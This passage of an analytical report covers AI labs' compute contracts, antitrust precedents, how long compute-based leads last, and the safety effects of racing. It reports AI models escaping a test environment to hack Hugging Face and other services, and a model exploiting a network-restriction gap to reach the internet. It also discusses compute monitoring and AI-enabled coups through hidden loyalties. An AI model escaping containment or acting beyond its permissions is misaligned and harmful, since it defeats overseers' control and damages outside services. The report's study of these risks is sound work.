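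The Commission is especially harsh on payments to obstruct a particular rival, which it calls "naked restrictions". After Intel won its appeal over rebates, the Commission fined it again in 2023 for the naked restrictions alone. A court later reduced the new fine from €376 million to about €237 million.

The Commission has also objected to long reservations of capacity, including capacity that the holder could use. In 2009, it was concerned that the energy company GDF Suez had booked most of France's gas import capacity for many years ahead. GDF Suez promised to reduce its share to below 50% by 2014, and the Commission closed the case without deciding whether the company had broken the law. The Commission also accused the Italian company ENI of hoarding pipeline capacity and refusing to offer it to competitors. In 2010, ENI agreed to sell its stakes in three international pipelines.

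The gas cases are probably the closest precedents for a large reservation of compute or chipmaking capacity. They would be hard to apply to a lab, because GDF Suez and ENI had been dominant in their home markets for decades and a gas supplier could not easily build another pipeline.

If neither company is dominant, the Commission can still challenge an exclusive contract as an anticompetitive agreement. Exclusive supply is generally safe when the supplier and the buyer each have no more than 30% of the market in question.

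### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ban the exclusive terms, as Alcoa's 1912 decree and Mylan's settlement did. In September 2025, a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised internet search barred it from making exclusive deals for its search engine and its Gemini app. A ban is easy to write and fairly easy to enforce, but it doesn't guarantee rivals any supply. Alcoa faced no new producer for almost 30 years after its covenants ended, and a ban would do little for an AI lab if the supplier had already sold its next two years of output.

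A court can also take away the profits. The $64.6 million in the Vyera case came from the states' claims, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not recover money the way it had from Mylan. Vyera had settled before trial on terms that Baker Botts' *Remedies in FTC's Vyera Case Create Strict Standard for Pharmaceutical Company Conduct* describes as designed to reopen competition. A monetary penalty would deter a lab less if the lab valued a few months' lead more than the amount it would likely have to pay.

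Forcing a company to release idle capacity would help its rivals more directly. A court or regulator could require a lab to offer any compute it hadn't used for, say, 90 days at the price it had paid. GDF Suez's promise shows that a company can give up long reservations in stages. But idle compute is harder to identify than idle pipeline space, because a lab can keep its chips busy with experiments of little value. The rule would also discourage labs from keeping a reserve for emergencies, and some might never have paid for the extra capacity if they had expected to lose it.

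Access orders are the most demanding remedy because they make a company serve its competitors. In 1912, the Supreme Court ordered the railway companies that controlled the St. Louis bridges to let other railways use them on fair terms. In 1973, the Court upheld an order that made an electricity company carry other suppliers' power over its lines. More recently, the Court has been reluctant to require sharing. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it warned that judges are poorly placed to set the price and terms of sharing, and that companies may invest less if they expect to have to share.

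Unlike many bridges and power lines, a full data centre has no room for another user. If a judge ordered Google to supply 50,000 TPUs to a competing lab, Google would have to take them from its own researchers or cloud customers. The judge would need to set the price, decide which labs qualified, and revise the order for each new generation of chips. Knowledge is easier to share. The 2025 order against Google also requires it to give some competitors part of its search data, and Alcoa had to license its bauxite-refining technology royalty-free.

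Alcoa could not make enough aluminium for the armed forces during the Second World War, so the government paid to double the country's capacity. The government later sold new plants to Reynolds and Kaiser, as Smith recounts, and they became Alcoa's first real American competitors. The courts supervised Alcoa until 1957.

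## How long a lead bought with scarce inputs lasts

The basic method of making aluminium hardly changed during Alcoa's long monopoly, but AI methods improve so fast that a lab with much less compute than the leader can often match the leader's current model within months.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI compares AI chips by their equivalent in Nvidia H100s, which launched in 2022. By the end of 2025, companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Google owned about 5 million, or a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad.

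Epoch AI found that the share of the world's AI compute owned by those five American companies rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, while China's share fell.

Labs often use compute they don't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five labs were using in December 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Lab | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
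|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together the five labs used about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the number running worldwide at about 16 million, so more than 60% were doing other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving other cloud customers. A lab that needs more compute can try to outbid those users before it has to take any from another lab.

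A lab also has to keep buying to keep its share. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total computing power grows at that rate, a lab that has 10% of it and stops buying will have 4% a year later. A rival that starts a gigawatt-scale data centre now will finish it in about two years, when the first lab will have about 1.6%.

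### From a compute gap to a gap in months

Labs keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute. Suppose the compute required falls by a factor of g each year. A rival with half the leader's compute can match the leader's present model once the requirement has halved, which takes ln 2 / ln g years, or 7.6 months if g is 3 and 3.2 months if g is 13. If the leader has R times as much compute as the rival, the delay is ln R / ln g years.

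Epoch has also estimated that AI gets 13 times cheaper each year, but that figure is not g, because it tracks the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). A lab can spend heavily on training a small model to make it cheap to run, so running costs can fall much faster than training costs.

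Estimates of g for training vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an older range of 2 to 6. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

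The estimates are uncertain partly because labs rarely disclose how much compute they used, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5, for example, came out a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the training compute. Calculating g from those two models alone gives 5 to the power of 12, or about 244 million.

The table gives the rival's delay for three values of g. The lower two rows use estimates of the American advantage over China, first for a single lab and then for the whole country.

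| Leader's compute divided by rival's | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 3.5 | 13.7 months | 6.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 9 | 24.0 months | 11.5 months | 6.7 months |

This kind of lead doesn't grow over time. If lab A has twice lab B's compute for three years and g is 10, B is 3.6 months behind at the end, just as it was at the start. If B then gets as much compute as A, the lead disappears once B has trained a new model. A contract that keeps B short of compute for two years therefore gives A a lead of a few months, and A holds it for about two years.

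B catches up sooner if its own compute is growing too. In an earlier example, B had 30 units to A's 50, both labs' compute doubled every six months, and B was about four and a half months behind A. That example left out improvements in methods. If they are included and g is 10, the delay falls to less than two months.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both labs know the same methods. If A keeps a better method secret, B will be further behind than its compute suggests. If B has the better method, it may be ahead despite having fewer chips.

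It also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally, which may not be true. In small experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, but in experiments 30 times bigger, it needed 26 times less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which reports these experiments, suggests that a decade of progress may have cut the compute required at very small scales only 20-fold. That would make g about 1.35, and a rival with half the compute would be more than two years behind.

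The largest training runs use about ten billion times more compute than the experiments did, so applying the results to frontier labs required a long extrapolation. But if the pattern holds, a lab with less compute gains less from each new method, so its true delay is longer than the formula gives.

A lab's total compute can also be a poor guide to how much it uses for research. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Suppose A has 100 units and uses 50 to serve customers, while B has 50 units and uses 10 to serve customers. That leaves A with 50 units for research and B with 40, so the delay at g = 10 is just over a month.

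### Export controls as a test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the closest thing to a natural experiment in denying rivals an input, but the government could bind nearly every supplier at once by law, which no lab could do by contract.

The United States has about nine times as much compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, according to Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Forethought. Some Chinese labs face a much wider gap. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

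Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In November 2026, the technology analyst Dan Wang put the gap at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

The gap also varies by capability. Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate could still be right, since a model can match another on general benchmarks and be worse at hacking.

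For a 3.5-fold gap, the formula gives 6.5 months at g = 10, which fits Wang's estimate well, and nearly 14 months at g = 3, which is too long. Either g is closer to 10, or Chinese labs have had help that the formula leaves out.

The controls account for only part of the American labs' lead of six to nine months. American labs earn far more revenue than Chinese labs, so they would probably have bought more compute in an open market too. The US government can bind almost every chip supplier and has gained its labs less than six to nine months, so a lab with a few exclusive contracts should expect to gain even less. This inference is uncertain mainly because the controls have leaked and changed, and a complete cut-off might have a larger effect.

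### How Chinese labs kept up

Chinese-made chips explain little of it. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper, but mainly because official Nvidia exports had paused. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, David Feith cited an estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips that year, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

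Foreign chips have probably helped more. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100s and H100s into China in 2024, by one very uncertain estimate. These would add to the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data point to another $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

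Chinese labs can also rent chips in other countries. Epoch counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so China's access to compute is greater than its 5% share suggests, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much greater. The United States has also loosened its export controls by deciding to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) expected this to help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term.

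Scarcity also gave Chinese labs a strong reason to save compute. A standard transformer compares each piece of text with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had developed a version that makes only some of these comparisons, and that Moonshot had developed a method that uses less compute for very long texts. These methods help Chinese labs catch up only until American labs copy them, which they are able to do.

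### Training on a rival's outputs

A follower can also save compute by distillation, in which it sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leader has already paid for much of the computing that made those answers good.

The savings can be very large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with only 3% of the compute. At g = 10, ordinary progress would take about a year and a half to save that much. But BERT was tiny by today's standards, and DistilBERT was trained on its full probabilities for each word, whereas a lab that buys access to a rival's model usually sees only the finished text.

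Distillation helps a follower stay close to the leader, but it is a poor way to overtake, because the follower's model learns from what the leader's model can already do. How close the follower stays depends on how soon it can use the leader's new model and how quickly it can train on the answers. Reserving twice as many chips does not protect the leader from distillation. The leader could stop selling access to its best model, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

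Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can distil models or steal them. This overstates the threat from distillation, because Chinese labs have had access to American models for years and are still months behind. The claim is fairer for theft, because a lab that obtained the leader's trained model would catch up at once, however little compute it had.

### Does more compute buy a lead?

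Every model at the frontier of Epoch's capability index since 2023 has come from the United States, which also has most of the compute. OpenAI probably used the most compute of any US lab in 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points.

Compute alone is not enough to put a lab ahead. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's models were still ahead. SpaceX owns the largest known AI data centre and rents part of it to Anthropic.

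Anthropic is the clearest case of a lab that bought compute late and still reached the front. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the lab spent only $433 million on compute in 2023. At the end of 2025, it had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. At g = 10, the formula puts a lab with that gap two months behind. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the index in September 2026, two points behind Astra. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so two points equal a little under two months. The formula's estimate is this close partly by luck, because both labs had added a lot of compute since December. Fable did beat Astra on software engineering.

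Anthropic's spending on compute grew about fourfold a year as it caught up, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its rise is therefore better evidence against pre-emption than against the need for compute. OpenAI and Google had bought far more and far earlier, but neither had taken so much of the supply that a latecomer couldn't get enough.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are evidence of catch-up by labs with much less money. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight index points. Four months is how long ago the closed models were at the open models' current level. The open models would need longer to reach the closed models' current level, almost seven months if they gain 14 points a year. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,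 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. Published figures are usually backward-looking, so they understate a lead when the leaders have recently sped up.

The gap also changes over time, which an average hides. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead with a breakthrough, such as models that reason at length before answering, and other labs then work out what it did and close the gap. On this account, a large stock of compute matters most just after a breakthrough, when the leader can train and sell the new kind of model on a scale that others can't yet afford.

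### Could a lead compound?

So far the leader and the follower have improved at the same speed. That may change as AI systems do more of the research, because a lab with more compute can then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute might make research only 1.9 times as fast, because some of the work can't be done in parallel. The faster lab would make as much progress in a year as the slower one makes in 23 months, so its lead would grow by about 11 months every year, whereas the formula keeps it constant. A lab that had extra compute for two years would still be far ahead after its rivals had bought as much.

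Whether progress would accelerate depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Researchers measure this with a number r, where doubling all the research ever done makes training 2^r times as efficient. If r is above 1 and AI systems do all the research, progress would accelerate, and even a small head start could become a huge one. If r is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the last, and progress slows.

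Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI explains that many of them assume g is 3, so they would rise several-fold if g is 10. But some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from training larger models, which would make the estimates too high. The same article says a runaway acceleration probably won't happen, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automating research at about 15%.

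Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up research. On about 2% of working days in spring 2025, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed a piece of work that would normally require very high effort. A year later, they did so on about 8% of working days. But the frontier of Epoch's index rose in a straight line from September 2024 to November 2026. The index has no natural unit, so a straight line is only weak evidence of steady progress.

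Even fully automated research could run into limits. Millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results, as the economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch. They might also need more chips. The largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. That makes a runaway acceleration through software alone less likely and chips more valuable to the lab that has them, since a rival couldn't replace big experiments with clever ideas.

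Copying limits how far ahead a lab can get, even if its lead compounds. If rivals can reproduce whatever the lab knew six months ago, the lab can never be more than six months ahead, however fast its research goes. Rivals can also use the leader's model to speed up their own research for as long as the leader sells it. Extra compute is therefore most likely to produce a lasting lead for a lab that keeps its methods and its best model to itself.

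## Effects on safety and on who controls advanced AI

A lab that is a few months ahead can use that time to test its models more carefully and still finish first. It can also use the time to earn money or extend its lead. Whether exclusive contracts and early capacity reservations make AI safer depends largely on how the leading lab uses that time and whether outsiders can influence its choice.

### The race model

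*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the classic argument for having fewer competitors. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

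Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s equals μ/(en). With more teams, each one is less likely to win, so it has less reason to care about the risk it adds.

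If every team knows every capability, the leader needs to consider only the team in second place. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.2, and it would rather have a nearly 20% chance of success than lose. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3. The second team could now win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has no reason to try. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

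The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that sees a close rival. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but not always. If each team knows only its own capability, μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

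In the model, locking up inputs reduces the chance of disaster only if the wider lead outweighs any increase in the rival's hostility, e. With e fixed at 1, a contract that widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%, whether the leader had gained compute or the rival had lost it. But a rival that loses its compute to an exclusive deal may become more hostile. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while e rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

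Shutting out weaker labs doesn't improve safety when capabilities are public, because the leader responds only to its closest rival. Reserving capacity early mostly hurts young labs that haven't yet signed supply contracts, so the type of exclusion most likely to succeed may improve safety the least.

The model also has only one race and one winner. In practice, labs release new models every few months, and a careless lab in fifth place can still cause an accident.

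### Does a leader spend its lead on safety?

In the model, the leader spends its whole lead on safety because it has no other use for it. In July 2023, when OpenAI was clearly ahead, it had plenty of other uses for its compute. It promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team never got that much. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, its compute grew so fast that the promised amount might have been only about 1% of the total by the end of 2025.

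Leading labs seem to take more care over safety than the labs behind them. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, had a panel of experts grade seven companies on safety. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta got a D despite having nearly as much compute as Anthropic. xAI also got a D, and the Chinese labs Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. These grades fit the idea that a lead leaves room for safety, but they could also reflect the labs' founders or budgets.

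A 2023 model by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager comes closer to describing the effect of input contracts, because it includes the price of compute. In the model, labs divide their spending between safety and performance. When the labs are evenly matched, more expensive compute makes them safer only if extra spending improves performance faster than it improves safety. A large enough subsidy to one lab can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, but subsidising a lab that is only somewhat more cautious than its rivals often makes the outcome worse. A cheap long-term contract works much like a subsidy to the lab that holds it, so by this reasoning it matters a great deal which lab signs first.

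Studies of other industries suggest that competition improves safety when customers can tell which provider is safer and benefit from choosing it. After England let patients choose their hospital in 2006, at prices fixed by the government, death rates fell faster where hospitals had more competitors. Competition can have the opposite effect on vehicle emissions tests, where drivers want to pass but other people breathe the fumes. A study of about 28 million tests in New York found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

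Businesses will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, so competing labs have a reason to provide one. But few customers will pay extra to reduce a small risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, and competition is more likely to harm than improve that kind of safety.

### Monitoring through compute

Governments can find a data centre far more easily than an algorithm. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the best input to regulate because outsiders can detect it, count it and keep people from using it, and because few companies make it. Belfield (2023), in *Compute and Antitrust*, makes a similar case to competition authorities, which would struggle to measure a company's talent or data.

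Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to use this. Cloud providers could report large training runs, and governments could keep an international register of AI chips. A risky run might need permission from several parties before the chips would carry it out. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these, if any, would be a good idea.

The concentration that makes monitoring possible is mostly among suppliers, and it existed before the labs signed their big contracts. A government that has leverage over TSMC and ASML can already trace most advanced chips, however many labs use them. Exclusive deals would only reduce the number of labs to monitor.

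Some of the labs' arrangements may make monitoring harder. When Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, both companies have a record of it, but Google's own researchers can use TPUs without any outside contract. Aguirre warns that this kind of integration can hide information that reporting rules depend on, though an integrated company may be better at protecting its models from theft. Spreading work over many suppliers can also make a lab harder to monitor, since each cloud provider sees only the part that runs on its own machines.

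Better training methods also weaken any rule based on the size of a training run. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, a lab could match this year's most dangerous model next year with a tenth of the compute. A regulator would have to keep lowering its compute threshold and watching more labs.

Monitoring could also increase risk-taking, because labs in the race model take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the labs' reports confidential. But the labs already reveal a lot to rivals in share prospectuses and press releases, including how much compute each of them will have and when.

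### Who can check the leader?

If only one lab has the most capable AI, the public depends heavily on the few people who run it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. People who attempt coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems could do much of the work those soldiers and officials do.

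Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that many institutions use. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Exclusive supply contracts mainly affect the last of these. A lead of three or four months would not normally be enough to take over a state, but it could be if AI were doing most of the research and improving so fast that systems a few months apart had completely different abilities.

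Competing labs provide some protection. Their staff can recognise what the leading lab's systems can do, and the leading lab's unhappy researchers and customers can go elsewhere. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Having more labs also means that more groups might misuse a powerful system, so the protection works only if no lab is far ahead of the others.

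Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge, which would make racing less dangerous but remove this protection. Aguirre sees the same tradeoff in policies meant to slow AI down. The EU's top competition official favors competition, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Outside researchers

Universities have far too little compute to check the leading labs' work by repeating it. In early 2024, Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 graphics processors. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the largest public machines for AI research, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, roughly 0.3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

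Labs' big reservations make chips somewhat more expensive for universities and small testing organisations. These groups usually rent chips for a few weeks at a time, so they pay the short-term price, which rises when labs have taken most of the supply under long contracts. But even without the reservations, no university could afford a frontier training run.

Outside evaluators depend more on access to the labs' models than on owning chips. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards in a secure environment on its premises. Its rules for the scheme cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This solves the compute problem for those four, but OpenAI decides whom to admit. An evaluator turned away by one lab can still learn something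 from the others while there are several leading labs, but it would learn very little if there were only one.

### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose a hidden fault has a 5% chance of appearing in any model in a year. If five unrelated models each serve a fifth of all hospitals, a fault will usually affect only a fifth of the hospitals at once, and the others can help. If one model serves every hospital, there is a 5% chance that they all fail together. The average number of hospital failures is the same in both cases, but society copes much better when they don't all happen at once.

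Having more labs reduces this danger less than the example implies. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Preserving five labs would therefore provide some variety, but much less than five independent models would.

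### Paying for idle chips

A lab with a take-or-pay contract saves no money when it stops training, unlike a lab that pays for compute as it uses it. A lab committed to $60 billion a year pays about $2.3 billion for two weeks of idle chips.

A take-or-pay contract can change a lab's decision about whether to stop training. Suppose a lab uses $1.15 billion of compute a week, values a week of training at $1.2 billion, and puts the expected cost of an accident that week at $300 million. If it pays only for the compute it uses, training loses $250 million a week, so it stops. If it owes the $1.15 billion anyway, it is $900 million better off training than leaving the chips idle, so it continues. Take-or-pay contracts deter rivals for the same reason, since the lab has to pay for the compute whether or not it uses it.

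The pressure is much weaker if the lab has another use for the chips. If it could earn $1 billion a week by using them to serve customers, it would do better to pause training. Labs that are turning customers away can switch chips to serving them, at least for a few weeks. During a year-long pause, the lab might run out of customers who wanted its existing models, particularly if competitors had released better ones.

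A lab that paused for a long time could also lose its funding. Amazon and Google, for example, can withhold some of the money they have promised Anthropic if it misses its targets. A lab could ask its suppliers for the right to postpone some purchases during a safety pause, but the suppliers would charge for that right, since they would have to find another customer at short notice.

### OpenAI's pause

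OpenAI paused training twice in the second half of 2026. In July, its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

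The second pause began on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Its November publication, *Managing frontier AI risk*, explains how it now contains and monitors models during research. OpenAI also decided not to resume the run in which the escape happened, so it lost some work as well as time. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

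ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for developers kept running throughout the 11-day pause in September. If all of OpenAI's research chips had stood idle during the pause, the company would have wasted about $570 million, based on its projected research spending of $19 billion for the year. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that shortly before the pause, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it lacked capacity. But OpenAI would have needed nearly 8 million new subscribers at that price to bring in $570 million in 11 days, so using those chips to serve customers could probably have recovered only part of the cost.

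OpenAI paused without having a long lead. It was less than two months ahead of Anthropic on Epoch AI's capability index, and 11 days without progress would use up about a fifth of that. Both pauses followed security failures, which seem to have mattered more than OpenAI's position in the race. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. After incidents of its own, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, 北京商报 reports.

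OpenAI still argues that a lab that pauses alone can lose ground to competitors, as summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Two short pauses don't show what a lab would do if safety required it to stop for six months, long enough for several rivals to pass it.

Some safety measures take compute for as long as the lab uses them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. If a lab had 100 units of compute and monitored 60 of them, it would need another 12 for the monitoring. If training methods become ten times more efficient each year, losing those 12 units would put the lab about three weeks behind. A lab with twice its rival's compute could run the same monitoring and still be about three months ahead. This is probably the best safety argument for reserving plenty of compute, and it doesn't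 require the lab to deny any to its rivals.

### Does signing first speed up the race?

Labs sign early partly because they expect others to, and their contracts pay for data centres and chip lines that suppliers might otherwise have built later. So each lab's attempt to get ahead can increase the compute available to all of them. For example, this might raise the growth of the leading labs' compute from 2.5-fold to fourfold a year. If their methods also became ten times as efficient each year in either case, the labs would make in 12 months the progress that would otherwise have taken nearly 14.

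That is a modest acceleration, and it depends on the contracts leading to new supply. While TSMC is short of cleanroom space, most early contracts for chips only decide who gets them. Contracts for power plants and data centres have more effect on total supply.

Some of the extra speed comes from the labs' obligation to pay for the compute they ordered. A lab that ordered too much out of caution will look for a use for it, and the obvious one is a larger training run. If it had waited to see what it needed, it might have bought less and trained more slowly.

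An exclusive contract that left chips idle would slow the excluded labs and might slow the field as a whole. But it would not limit how fast the lab that signed it could train, so anyone who wanted slower progress for safety reasons would do better to seek an agreement that covered that lab too.

### Safety agreements and competition law

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman said the change would have a cost but be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Having few leading labs made these endorsements easier, because four labs form only six pairs that have to trust each other, while ten would form 45.

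Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that certain safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the company confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use these remarks as evidence that the labs knew they were taking a legal risk, but do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They say the slowdown could harm people who pay for the labs' products, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

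Labs may not be able to defend an agreement simply by showing that it made AI safer. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition.

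Many forms of cooperation carry less risk. A lab that pauses on its own hasn't made an agreement with anyone, so OpenAI's decision to stop training was lawful in itself. Labs can usually share safety research, warn each other about security holes or develop common tests, provided they don't also exchange prices or product plans. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. For example, under a 1984 law, companies that notify the government of a joint research project owe only actual damages, not triple, if they lose a lawsuit over it.

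Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this conflict in 2021, mainly under European law, and thought that careful design could keep much safety cooperation legal. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a shared standard as generally lawful if any company can take part in setting it, the process is open, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to follow it. A common test for dangerous abilities could meet those conditions, but a binding promise not to train larger models would fail the last one because the labs would have to follow it.

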